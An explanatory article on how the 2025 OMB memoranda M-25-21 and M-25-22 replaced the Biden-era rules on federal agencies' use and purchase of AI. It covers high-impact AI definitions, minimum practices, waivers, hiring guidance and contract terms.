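# The White House rules for federal agencies' use and purchase of AI: how M-25-21 and M-25-22 replaced M-24-10 and M-24-18

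## What are these memos, and why were they replaced in April 2025?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, oversees how federal agencies spend money and operate. It also sets the rules for the agencies' own use of artificial intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the current rules gives examples of that use, including software that helps clinicians at the Department of Veterans Affairs find nodules in lung scans and a rover that steers itself across Mars with limited direction from Earth.

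OMB writes these rules as memoranda to the heads of agencies. Since April 3, 2025, M-25-21 has governed how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 has governed how they buy it. They replaced two Biden-era memoranda, M-24-10 of March 28, 2024 (use) and M-24-18 of September 24, 2024 (purchase). The first number in each name is the federal fiscal year, and the second is a running count.

### An instruction inside the government

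These memos are binding orders from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to the rest of the executive branch. OMB explained its authority to issue them in a reply to public comments on the draft of M-24-10, OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Federal law has long allowed OMB to make binding government-wide policy on information technology, and Congress added two statutes specific to AI in 2020 and 2022.

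One commenter doubted that any of this let OMB force an agency to stop using an AI system that broke the rules. OMB replied that it had that power, citing in part a clause in the 2022 statute that lets its director address "any other issue or concern" he considers relevant to protecting privacy and government data. That is a broad reading of the clause, which expires in December 2027.

Some commenters wanted OMB to make budget approval depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that because neither the statutes nor the executive orders specified such a consequence, and it pointed to the other oversight methods it already had. OMB therefore decides what to do when an agency does not comply.

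Biden's OMB director, Shalanda Young (2024), gave M-24-10 the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* and included a footnote stating that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Trump's director, Russell Vought (2025), kept those words in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

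If a veteran lost a benefit because an agency trusted a faulty AI score and skipped the testing that M-25-21 requires, she could not sue for breach of the memo. She would need to sue under another law, such as the Constitution's guarantee of due process or the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts review agency decisions. As OMB stressed in 2024, the memo's safeguards add to such laws rather than replace them. Under the same footnote, if a court blocks one provision, the others are meant to stay in force.

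The memos also don't usually bind companies that sell AI to the government. They govern agencies, and binding a contractor generally takes a clause in the procurement regulations or in an agency's own rules, as Brookings, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025).

### The two statutes

Congress passed the AI in Government Act in December 2020. Section 104 (reprinted in full in the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes*) gave OMB 270 days to send every agency head a memorandum on AI. The memorandum had to inform agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, recommend ways to remove barriers to its use while protecting civil liberties, civil rights and security, and identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. OMB had to publish a draft for comment first. Once OMB issued the memorandum, each agency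 had 180 days to post either a plan for complying or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years.

The 270 days ran out in September 2021. M-24-10 came two and a half years later.

The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 also covered purchasing. It gave OMB a year to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts follow the guidance on use, protect privacy and civil rights, settle the ownership and security of data, and address tampering. OMB must update this at least every two years until the provision expires on December 23, 2027. The act also directed OMB to require public inventories of agencies' AI uses for five years.

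The Trump administration could therefore rewrite the Biden memos, but it could not withdraw them without replacements and still meet its statutory duties. Vought acknowledged this in M-25-21, which he described as a memorandum required by the 2020 act. The acts set only loose requirements for content, though. Section 104 lists topics but does not require the mandatory safeguards for risky uses, or the Chief AI Officer whom each agency must now appoint to promote AI and oversee its risks. A later OMB director could drop much of M-25-21 and still comply with the acts, as long as the memo still addressed barriers to AI use, officials' responsibilities, civil rights and bias.

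The act requires a public comment period for the original memorandum but does not repeat that requirement for updates. Young considered public comments before issuing M-24-10. M-25-21 does not mention a public draft. It is debatable whether M-25-21, which "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10, counts as an update.

On December 3, 2020, a few weeks before the AI in Government Act became law, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which sets out nine principles for trustworthy AI in government. The 2022 act requires OMB's director to consider those principles when drafting the guidance on use. Biden's M-24-10 cited the order, and Trump's 2025 memos rely on it more heavily. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), opens with the order and tells purchasing teams to look for risks to the nine principles before they buy.

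### From Executive Order 14110 to April 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. It called for OMB to issue guidance to agencies and for agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers. OMB released a draft memorandum two days later. In its Federal Register notice, OMB (2023) presented the memorandum as carrying out both the new order and the two statutes.

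The comment period on the draft of M-24-10 ran from November 2 to December 5, 2023 and drew 208 written submissions. OMB refused requests for more time but made changes to the text, such as adding a duty to share custom-built AI code and requiring agencies to publish a summary whenever they excused a system from a safeguard. It rejected a proposal to sort AI into tiers of risk as the European Union does. OMB issued the final M-24-10 in March 2024 and M-24-18 in September. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to bring their systems into line with M-24-10, seven weeks before the change of president.

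On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). It revoked 78 presidential orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110, but neither OMB memo. Both memos stayed in force because revoking an order does not automatically undo what officials have done under it, and because the memos were also based on statutes. Executive Order 14148 left the follow-up to a review by the heads of two White House policy councils. Brookings also observed that the repeal did not address the actions agencies had already taken.

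Three days later, Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave OMB's director 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary" to fit a new policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance". It also ordered a wider review of everything done under Executive Order 14110. If officials found a measure that obstructed the new policy and could not change it immediately, they were to grant any exemptions it already allowed.

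The order's 60-day deadline, counted from January 23, fell on March 24. OMB issued the new memos ten days late, on April 3. It rescinded both old memos, although the order did not require full replacement, and kept whole paragraphs of the old text in M-25-21. Some secondary accounts give other dates. Brookings dates the memos April 15, and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, dates the accompanying fact sheet April 7. Both memos are dated April 3, and their deadlines run from the day of issue.

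In December 2025, OMB supplemented the two memos with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which set further terms for contracts to buy large language models. M-25-21's framework was still in use in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies on which AI hiring tools probably fall outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

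An executive order of September 29, 2026, summarized in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government with "Super Intelligence". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now, so the new name does not change what the memos cover.

### The White House's reasons

The White House gave its reasons for the change in a press release. Lynne Parker, second in command at the White House science office, said the new memos would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and support a competitive American AI market. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, said agencies faced a widening gap in adopting AI, "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

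In the fact sheet, the White House contrasted its "forward-leaning" approach with "the risk-averse approach of the previous administration". It promised fewer reporting requirements for purchasing and said that accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval.

Barbaccia's claim is the one that can be tested, but the release includes no adoption figures and no example of a project that M-24-10 held up. If anything, the success stories in the fact sheet weaken his claim. The lung-scan software, the Mars rover and a Justice Department project on the global drug market were all running by the week the new memos came out, so the old rules had not stopped them. The old rules may still have prevented other projects, since a project that never started would not appear on such a list.

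The stated complaint in the two documents was about process and attitude rather than safeguards as such. The White House promised to keep "strong protections for Americans' privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties", and M-25-21 still requires extra checks for what it calls high-impact AI.

### Whom and what the rules cover

The two administrations' memos hardly differ in scope. Both memos on use apply to executive departments, military departments, government corporations, the Executive Office of the President and the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Executive Orders 13960 and 14110 had left out the independent regulators. OMB could include them because the two statutes adopt an existing definition of "agency" that covers them. That definition excludes the Federal Election Commission, the Government Accountability Office, government-owned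 laboratories run by contractors, and the local governments of Washington, D.C. and the US territories. Some duties apply only to the 24 largest departments and agencies, known as the "CFO Act agencies".

The definition of "AI" comes from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Under guidance Vought added, machine learning and generative AI count, and no system is too simple to qualify, but software that only follows rules written by people does not count. The requirements apply to the AI function, not the whole computer system around it.

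M-25-21 does not apply to an agency when it writes rules for private companies' use of AI. Nor does it apply when an agency examines an AI product because the product's maker is under investigation, but it does apply if the agency then uses that product to investigate someone else. The memo also excludes tests and standards meant for general use, and basic and applied research, unless the research is aimed at a particular application for the agency.

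M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by its own choice, or common commercial products with AI built in. Vought told agencies to decide whether a product falls under the second exception by asking whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary word processor that corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but one that an agency uses mainly for its AI features probably would not.

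The largest exclusion is for national security. The rules don't apply to AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. Commenters on the 2023 draft feared that agencies would apply the label to law enforcement and immigration systems with only a slight security purpose. OMB replied that federal law limits the label's use and that Executive Order 14110 required the exclusion. That order was later revoked, but the exclusion stayed. Vought referred agencies to existing Defense Department and intelligence policies instead. Trump added to those policies in June 2026 with a directive that urges national security agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

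The intelligence agencies also have exemptions that do not depend on the type of system. M-25-21 encourages them to apply the safeguards for high-impact AI but does not require it, and it exempts them from the public inventory. M-25-22 does not apply to them at all. The Defense Department's exemption is narrower. Congress exempted it from the inventory in 2022, and M-25-21 does the same, but the department has no general exemption from the safeguards. If it uses AI to screen applicants for civilian jobs, and the system is not a national security system, it must meet the same requirements as any other department.

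## Which uses of AI count as high-impact, and what must agencies do about them?

Under M-25-21, what an agency must do depends on whether its use of AI counts as "high-impact". An agency that uses AI to help decide who gets asylum, a public benefit or a federal job may have to test the software, assess its effects in writing and let people appeal. For uses such as transcribing meetings or sorting incoming email, it has little to do beyond reporting them.

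### From two categories to one

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. Vought listed six:

- privacy, civil liberties or civil rights
- access to jobs, housing, education, credit, insurance and other programs
- access to critical government services or resources
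- people's health and safety
- public safety or critical infrastructure
- strategic assets, such as high-value property and classified information

M-24-10 had covered similar uses with two categories. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organization that significantly affected their rights, opportunities or access to services. It was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Some uses, such as medical diagnosis, fell into both categories. Agencies had more duties for rights-impacting uses.

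*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) concludes that the old and new definitions cover largely the same AI. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 as a Biden White House official, and the article treats the survival of its structure as part of that memo's legacy. The conclusion about the definitions is mostly right. The clearest exception is the environment, which Vought left out of the new definition. AI that controls a plant's emissions now counts as high-impact only if it affects one of the six listed interests, such as human health.

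Both memos use the phrase "principal basis" without defining it. Vought added a footnote explaining that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact area without counting as high-impact if the decision doesn't really rest on its output. He also wrote that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

### The list of presumed uses

Each memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be covered. M-24-10 had 28 entries across two lists, and M-25-21 has 15 in one. A change in the opening words may matter more than the shorter list. M-24-10 applied the presumption wherever AI would "control or significantly influence" a listed outcome, while M-25-21 applies it only where the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action.

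That makes the new presumption partly circular. Under M-24-10, an agency had to treat an influential tool as covered until its Chief AI Officer found otherwise. Read literally, M-25-21 applies the presumption only after the agency has decided that the tool is a principal basis for a decision. But the memo also requires written documentation when an official finds that a use in a listed category falls outside the definition of high-impact, which makes more sense if the presumption comes first.

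Policing, immigration, benefits, health care and federal employment all stayed on the list, which still includes facial recognition by law enforcement, crime forecasts, parole decisions, patient diagnosis and eligibility for benefits. The employment entry now covers only federal jobs. It added the reassignment of workers to new tasks or teams, and dropped workplace surveillance and the tracking of time spent on tasks. The immigration entry covers risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking access to the country but no longer mentions forecasts of migration.

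Vought removed these uses, among others:

- protecting elections and voting infrastructure
- controlling industrial emissions and managing industrial waste
- detecting emotions, thoughts or deception
- imitating a person's voice or likeness without consent
- screening tenants, valuing homes and underwriting mortgages
- scoring credit and choosing whom to audit
- matching children for adoption, recommending custody and protecting elderly or disabled people
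- the whole education entry, from detecting plagiarism to deciding who gets student aid

A use dropped from the list can still be high-impact. If an agency used software to choose tenants, the decision would affect access to housing, which is part of the definition. Student aid may also fall under the entry for federal benefits and loans. But when a use isn't listed, no official has to explain to the Chief AI Officer in writing why the safeguards don't apply, so an agency can more easily overlook it.

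### The seven minimum practices

An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices or "safely discontinue use" of the AI function. Each practice has a counterpart in M-24-10.

| Practice | M-25-21 | M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the AI, identify expected benefits and plan for risks, with real-world outcomes in mind | Test in conditions close to real use, and show that the AI will deliver its benefits and that safeguards sufficiently reduce its risks |
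| Impact assessment | Record purpose, data, likely effects and costs; obtain an independent review inside the agency; have an official sign to accept the risk | Record purpose, data and risks, with special attention to underserved communities; obtain a separate independent evaluation |
| Monitoring | Test and review periodically "where feasible", including for possible breaches of privacy and civil rights law | Review at least yearly and after significant changes, with new tests; monitor rights-impacting AI for discrimination |
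| Training | Train operators periodically on the specific system | Same, and address automation bias, people's tendency to favor a machine's suggestions |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe when practicable | Identify decisions that the AI may not make without extra human oversight; provide a fail-safe if nobody can step in immediately |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", for all high-impact AI | Offer human review and a possible remedy, "where practicable", for rights-impacting AI only |
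| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, on all high-impact AI | Consult affected communities and seek public comment, for rights-impacting AI only |

Appeals and public feedback apply to more systems than before. Under M-24-10, an agency did not have to offer appeals for AI that affected only safety, such as software controlling a dam. M-25-21 extends the duty to such systems, but only "when appropriate," so an agency could easily decide that dam software does not need an appeals process.

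The signature is also new. The independent reviewer's comments must go to the official who accepts the risk, so if the AI later causes harm, there should be a record of who approved it and what warnings they received. But the reviewer has a weaker role than under M-24-10, which required the reviewer to check that the expected benefits outweighed the potential risks. Under M-25-21, the reviewer points out concerns and gaps, and the official can sign despite them.

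### What agencies no longer have to do

The largest deletion from M-24-10 concerns discrimination. M-24-10 required agencies to test whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. They also had to assess whether data such as ZIP codes could stand in for race or another protected trait. If an agency couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions, as far as the law allowed.

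M-25-21 does not require agencies to compare how well an AI system works for different groups. They must still describe any information about protected classes in the data, assess the possible effects on civil rights and monitor for violations of civil rights law. An agency could do all of that without learning, for example, that its software makes twice as many mistakes about older applicants.

The government has also narrowed its view of what counts as unlawful discrimination. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the Uniform Guidelines, federal standards for employee selection, were unlawful because they encouraged race-conscious decisions through "disparate impact" liability. Under that doctrine, a practice can be illegal because its results are unequal, even if no one intended to discriminate. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency,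 then announced that it had removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. An agency that adopts this view has less reason to look for unequal results when it checks for violations of the law.

Vought also dropped the duty to notify people. M-24-10 required agencies to tell individuals when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and to explain any right to appeal. Agencies also had to give reasonable notice to people who used a service that relied on AI and were likely to be affected by it. Agencies still publish an inventory of their AI uses as a spreadsheet on their websites, but few people denied a benefit would think to check it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks agencies to write the inventory in plain language where appropriate.

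M-24-10 gave people the right to opt out of AI in favor of a human only where practicable, and a Chief AI Officer could waive that right if honoring it would cause the agency undue hardship or make the service less fair. M-25-21 has no general opt-out.

M-24-10 told agencies that they "should not use" AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. M-25-21 drops that test but keeps the requirement that agencies stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks. An agency can therefore keep using a system that has little benefit, as long as it properly mitigates the risks.

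Friedler and Selbst cautioned against treating every deletion as a policy choice. By their count, M-25-21 has about 9,700 words and M-24-10 about 14,700, so some passages may have been cut to save space. But they interpreted the loss of notice and opt-outs as part of a move away from individual rights and redress. The wider duty to offer appeals complicates that interpretation, though an appeal is less useful to someone who doesn't know that AI was involved.

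### Determinations, waivers and pilots

Agencies can avoid some or all of the practices in three ways. The first is a determination, a written finding that a listed use does not meet the definition. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could make one, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" makes the finding and notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing. The officer can overrule it at any time but does not have to approve it first. Vought told agencies to consider the AI's output and potential risks but did not require a formal risk assessment for the finding.

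M-25-21 is inconsistent about reporting these determinations to OMB. Under the main text, Chief AI Officers must provide them "upon request". The table of actions at the end requires agencies to report them directly to OMB every year and 30 days after significant modifications, but it cites a paragraph that deals only with waivers. In its 2025 reporting guidance, OMB set up a form for waivers but no separate process for determinations, so "upon request" appears to be the rule in practice. M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it.

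An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the required practices for a high-impact use of AI. The officer must first find, in a written risk assessment, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. This test has the same wording in M-25-21 as in Biden's M-24-10, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, mistakenly described the new standard as more permissive.

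The officers who apply M-25-21's waiver test may have changed their approach. The administration wants them to be "change agents and AI advocates", a phrase quoted by the government-relations firm ML Strategies. Departments can also add waivers to their own rules. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (October 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had authorized its Chief AI Officer to waive any requirement in its AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. The directive doesn't loosen the waiver test in M-25-21.

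M-25-21 adds an exemption from the minimum practices for pilots with real users. The Chief AI Officer must certify the pilot, the agency must track it centrally, and its scale and duration must be limited, though the memo sets no maximum number of users or months. Agencies must still apply the minimum practices to pilots where practicable. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to use pilots as a last stage of testing, but it exempted AI from the practices only when an agency was evaluating a possible purchase or testing under controlled conditions.

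When possible, agencies must give people who may interact with a pilot enough notice to choose whether to take part. Someone may therefore have a right to notice and an opt-out during a pilot but lose both once the agency fully deploys the same tool. Pilots are also less visible in OMB's inventory, which covers testing, impact assessments and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

Under M-24-10, OMB could give an agency up to one extra year to bring a particular use of AI into compliance. M-25-21 has no such extension, so an agency that could not meet the April 2026 deadline had to stop using the AI unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applied.

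### A fraud flag under both memos

Suppose a federal benefits agency uses software that scores each claim for signs of fraud. A high score puts the payment on hold, and an investigator then decides whether to deny the claim.

Under M-24-10, detecting fraud against government services was on the rights-impacting list, and a score that holds up payments clearly influences the outcome. The agency would have had to follow the safeguards unless its Chief AI Officer determined that the use was not rights-impacting or granted a waiver. It would have had to test the software in realistic conditions, check whether it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and tell claimants when the AI led to an adverse decision, although it could delay the notice during an active investigation. Young did not expect agencies to consult suspects about such a tool, and suggested civil society groups or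 academics instead. Claimants would have had no opt-out, because M-24-10 exempted tools used solely against fraud from that requirement.

Fraud detection is on Vought's list too, but whether the software counts as high-impact now depends more on how the investigator uses its score. The software is high-impact if she denies claims because of the score. But if she collects bank and employment records and bases her decision on them, an official could find that the score is not a principal basis for the denial.

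The hold on the payment is harder to exclude from the definition. The score alone triggers it, before anyone has examined the claim, and going weeks without a payment could easily be a "material" effect. Since the definition covers actions as well as decisions, the better reading is that this software is high-impact however careful the investigator is. The agency would have a stronger case that it isn't if the score only changed the order in which she reviewed files and payments continued in the meantime.

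If the tool is high-impact, the agency must follow all seven practices, including an analysis of the tool's costs and expected savings. Claimants get human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate. The agency doesn't have to compare false alarms across groups or tell claimants that software flagged their claims. A claimant who loses may therefore challenge the investigator's reasoning without questioning the score that started the case.

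### The hiring memo

Hiring has become the most detailed test of the phrase "principal basis". The list of presumed uses includes pre-employment screening, but on August 27, 2026, OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) identified four uses as generally not high-impact:

- drafting job descriptions, announcements and interview questions
- helping officials evaluate applicants, for example by screening résumés against minimum qualifications
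- checking files for missing documents or errors before a final job offer
- analyzing completed hiring in aggregate

OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion, that review, not the AI's output, justifies the decision. If officials only sign off on what the AI produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. For résumé screening, the official must consider the whole application and be able to justify the result from the original documents.

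OPM extended this reasoning to AI that scores or ranks candidates. Such a tool can fall outside the high-impact category if an official can trace each score to the approved scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and then certifies the result. If nobody can review how the AI arrived at the score, the tool is probably high-impact, even if an official certifies the result.

These are OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, not official OMB rulings. Each agency must still examine its own process and document its finding. OPM supplied fill-in-the-blank templates for determinations and waivers. It also reminded agencies that other duties still apply, including veterans' preference, disability access and privacy law.

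Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, explained the reasons for the memo in a blog post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. He wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. He blamed their incentives, since an HR employee who tries AI risks accusations of misuse, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

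Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicant evaluation. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he argued that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates will "pretty logically" have a large influence on who gets the job, yet may not be subject to the safeguards. He added that many agencies had used similar reasoning in their latest inventories.

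His objection has some support in M-25-21. Vought acknowledged that risks can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision. He also wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so a decision could rest on both an AI summary and the official's own judgment. OPM's conditions would answer much of the objection if officials followed them fully, but reading every application in full would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. An agency's case for leaving the tool out of the high-impact category weakens as it relies more on the tool for speed.

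### The dispute over the threshold

Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Langevin criticized the merged category as more general than those it replaced and said M-25-21 leaves too much to each agency's discretion. She accepted that a hospital system and a law enforcement agency face different risks, but argued that the procedures for managing those risks should be consistent, because otherwise the protection people receive would depend on an agency's staff and budget.

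She found signs of this in agencies' compliance plans. The General Services Administration had a specialist team to review potentially high-impact uses. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small agency whose work involves criminal justice, was still developing its procedures. Langevin also noted that 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025, which made it hard to tell how much AI expertise remained. Her evidence shows that agencies were unevenly prepared, but readers can't tell from a compliance plan whether the new threshold let a harmful system through.

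Calls for a lighter rule predate M-25-21. When OMB published the draft of M-24-10, technology trade groups and other commenters warned that its definitions could impose high-impact controls on low-risk AI, according to GovExec's *Experts warn that OMB's AI guidance could slow federal adoption* (2023). Vought adopted a similar principle, telling agencies to keep risk management "proportionate to the anticipated risk". With a single category, staff also no longer have to decide whether a use affects rights, safety or both. The law firm Perkins Coie thought the focus on high-impact systems might make the rules easier for some agencies to apply, but could also make risky uses below the threshold less visible.

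M-25-21 is simpler than M-24-10, but not clearly more proportionate. M-24-10 had a basic set of practices and added more for AI that affected people's rights. M-25-21 has one set for all high-impact AI and no mandatory minimum practices for other AI. An agency can adjust how thoroughly it carries out each practice, but if it finds that a tool's output is not a principal basis for a decision or action, none of the seven practices is required. That gives agencies a strong incentive to argue that a tool is not high-impact, even when it would need only modest safeguards.

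## How did the rules for buying AI change?

An agency that buys high-impact AI can't follow the minimum practices without the vendor's help. It may need the vendor's test results, details of the training data and access for its own tests. If the contract doesn't require the vendor to provide these, the vendor can refuse or charge extra. M-25-22 sets out what agencies should settle before they sign. At 13 pages, it is less than half as long as M-24-18, the memo it replaced.

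### Which purchases and contracts are covered

M-25-22 applies to AI that an agency buys as a product and to AI built into other software, except common commercial products such as an ordinary word processor. Vought's test for this exception depends partly on whether the agency will use the product mainly for its AI, so the memo could apply when one agency buys a piece of office software but not when another buys the same software.

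M-24-18, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), used the same test and gave a word processor customized for an agency as an example of a covered product. Vought cut the example, but customization is still part of his test.

M-25-22 applies to contracts that result from solicitations (requests for bids) issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memo's release. It also applies to older contracts that an agency renews or extends by exercising an option after that date. A contract with no options left can run to its end on its original terms.

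M-24-18 had been stricter than M-25-22 about existing contracts. Agencies had until November 1, 2024 to identify every contract involving rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, and until December 1 to make those contracts comply. For other AI contracts, M-24-18 had a 180-day delay, as M-25-22 does. That delay ended on March 23, 2025, and Vought rescinded M-24-18 11 days later, so many of its terms had hardly begun to apply.

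M-25-22 sets no deadline for updating existing contracts. But the minimum practices in M-25-21 apply to high-impact AI even under old contracts, so an agency may have to assess a system without a contractual right to the information it needs.

### One purchase from planning to closeout

A department might want software that reads medical files and recommends which disability claims to approve. The table separates what M-25-22 would require of that department from what the memo only recommends.

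| Stage | The department must | The department should |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify foreseeable uses and, as far as practicable, judge whether any is likely to be high-impact | Bring together staff who know purchasing, security, privacy, civil rights and other relevant fields |
| Market research | No specific duty | Watch the software work in realistic conditions, where practicable |
| Solicitation | Disclose a likely high-impact use, when practicable; tell vendors what documentation it will need; include terms on data and intellectual property | Ask for proposals that make it easier to change vendors later |
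| Selection | Test the proposed software as far as practicable | Check the proposals for new risks |
| Contract | Cover data, intellectual property, privacy, vendor lock-in, regular testing and the M-25-21 safeguards | Consider requiring notice of new AI features |
| Monitoring | Oversee the system and watch for new risks to privacy and civil rights | Check periodically whether it is worth its cost; decide what would justify ending its use |
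| Closeout | No specific duty | Agree with the vendor on data formats, transfers and continued access |

Deciding early whether a use is high-impact matters to bidders as well as to the department. If the department states in the solicitation that examiners will rely on the software's recommendations, vendors can include the cost of the extra documentation in their bids.

When the department runs its own evaluation, it must choose the test data, such as old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. The vendor should not have access to that data, because it could tune the software to those files and get a misleadingly good score. Under M-24-18, agencies were to keep the data from vendors only "to the extent practicable", and Vought removed that qualification. The department can instead let the vendor do the testing, but it must monitor the work closely and get results detailed enough for someone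 else to verify, if practicable.

Vought also narrowed the rule on disclosing tests. Under M-24-18, a contract could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a system or what it found. M-25-22 protects only the right to disclose the vendor's methods and results "internally". A vendor could therefore negotiate a ban on publishing poor results without violating this part of the memo.

Agencies had to comply fully by September 30, 2025, but they had 270 days, until December 29, to update the internal purchasing procedures that staff would use to comply.

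### "The primary basis"

M-25-21 defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for certain decisions. A footnote in M-25-22 restates the definition with the phrase "the primary basis" instead. A decision can have several principal bases, but "the primary basis" suggests only one. If an examiner gives equal weight to the software's recommendation and her own reading of the file, the software could meet the first definition but not the second.

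M-25-21's wording should prevail, because M-25-22's footnote presents its definition as the one "provided in" M-25-21. The difference may be a drafting mistake. But a purchasing team might read only M-25-22, tell bidders that the use is not high-impact and leave the documentation terms out of the contract. If the agency later applied M-25-21 correctly, it would need an impact assessment, and the vendor would face requests it had not priced into its bid. Vendors can reduce that risk by asking, before they bid, which definition the agency used.

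### Data, ownership and vendor lock-in

Under M-25-22, agencies should ensure that their contracts permanently ban using their non-public data, or the AI's output, to train "publicly or commercially available" AI without the agency's explicit consent. M-24-18 had listed a similar ban as a best practice but did not limit it to non-public data. Read literally, the new ban does not cover models that a vendor trains only for its own internal use. Another provision narrows that gap, since agencies should let vendors collect and keep government data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it.

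Under M-25-22, contracts must state who owns what, but the memo does not prescribe the same terms for every purchase. If the disability department pays a vendor to adapt a general model to its claims, the contract has to settle who owns the adapted model and what each side may do with it. The department should also make sure it can keep using the parts it needs to run and monitor the system as long as necessary.

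These terms affect vendor lock-in, the dependence on one supplier that arises when switching would cost too much. Contracts must address it, but agencies can choose from several protections:

- training or documentation that passes the vendor's knowledge to agency staff
- data and models in forms that another vendor can use
- rights to code and models produced under the contract
- clear licensing terms and prices

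M-24-18 contained most of this in more detail. It also called for services without "egress fees", which cloud companies charge customers who move their data elsewhere, and it opposed contract terms that stopped agencies from sharing prices with each other. M-25-22 mentions neither, although a footnote still favors uniform public prices and discourages minimum-spending deals. Agencies can still negotiate on both points, but they can no longer cite an OMB memo that calls for them when a vendor resists.

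Vought also softened the rule on new AI features. M-24-18 said purchasing officials should require vendors to give notice before adding AI to a product already under contract. M-25-22 says agencies "should consider" requiring that notice. Without the requirement, an agency could buy ordinary case-management software and later find that an update had added AI that ranks its cases.

### The preference for American-made AI

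M-25-22 says that it is US policy "to buy American" and to maximize the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States". M-24-18's purchasing rules had no such preference. The new policy is one short paragraph that cites Executive Order 14179 and includes the qualifier "consistent with applicable law".

Vought did not define "developed and produced". The memo doesn't say whether a product counts as American if a US company adapts a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, or trains its own model in a data center abroad. It also doesn't tell agencies how much extra to pay for an American product, how to score one against a better foreign rival or how to approve an exception. The preference is stated as a general policy and doesn't appear in the memo's step-by-step purchasing instructions or its table of required actions.

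### What Vought dropped from M-24-18

The loss of the incident-reporting requirement may matter most. M-24-18 required agencies, to the greatest extent practicable, to make vendors report serious AI incidents within 72 hours or another timely period that suited the severity. Each agency would define "serious", but the memo's examples included loss of life, harm to people's rights and the failure of an agency's mission. M-25-22 has no equivalent requirement, though it encourages agencies to require vendors to monitor performance and fix unacceptable behavior. Other rules still cover security incidents and breaches of personal data, but software can misread thousands of disability files without any breach.

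M-24-18 also had a long section on generative AI bought for general use across an agency, with vendor requirements that M-25-22 does not include. Vendors had to build in ways, such as watermarks, to identify realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. They also had to document how they trained and tested their models, share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and work to prevent false, illegal or violent output.

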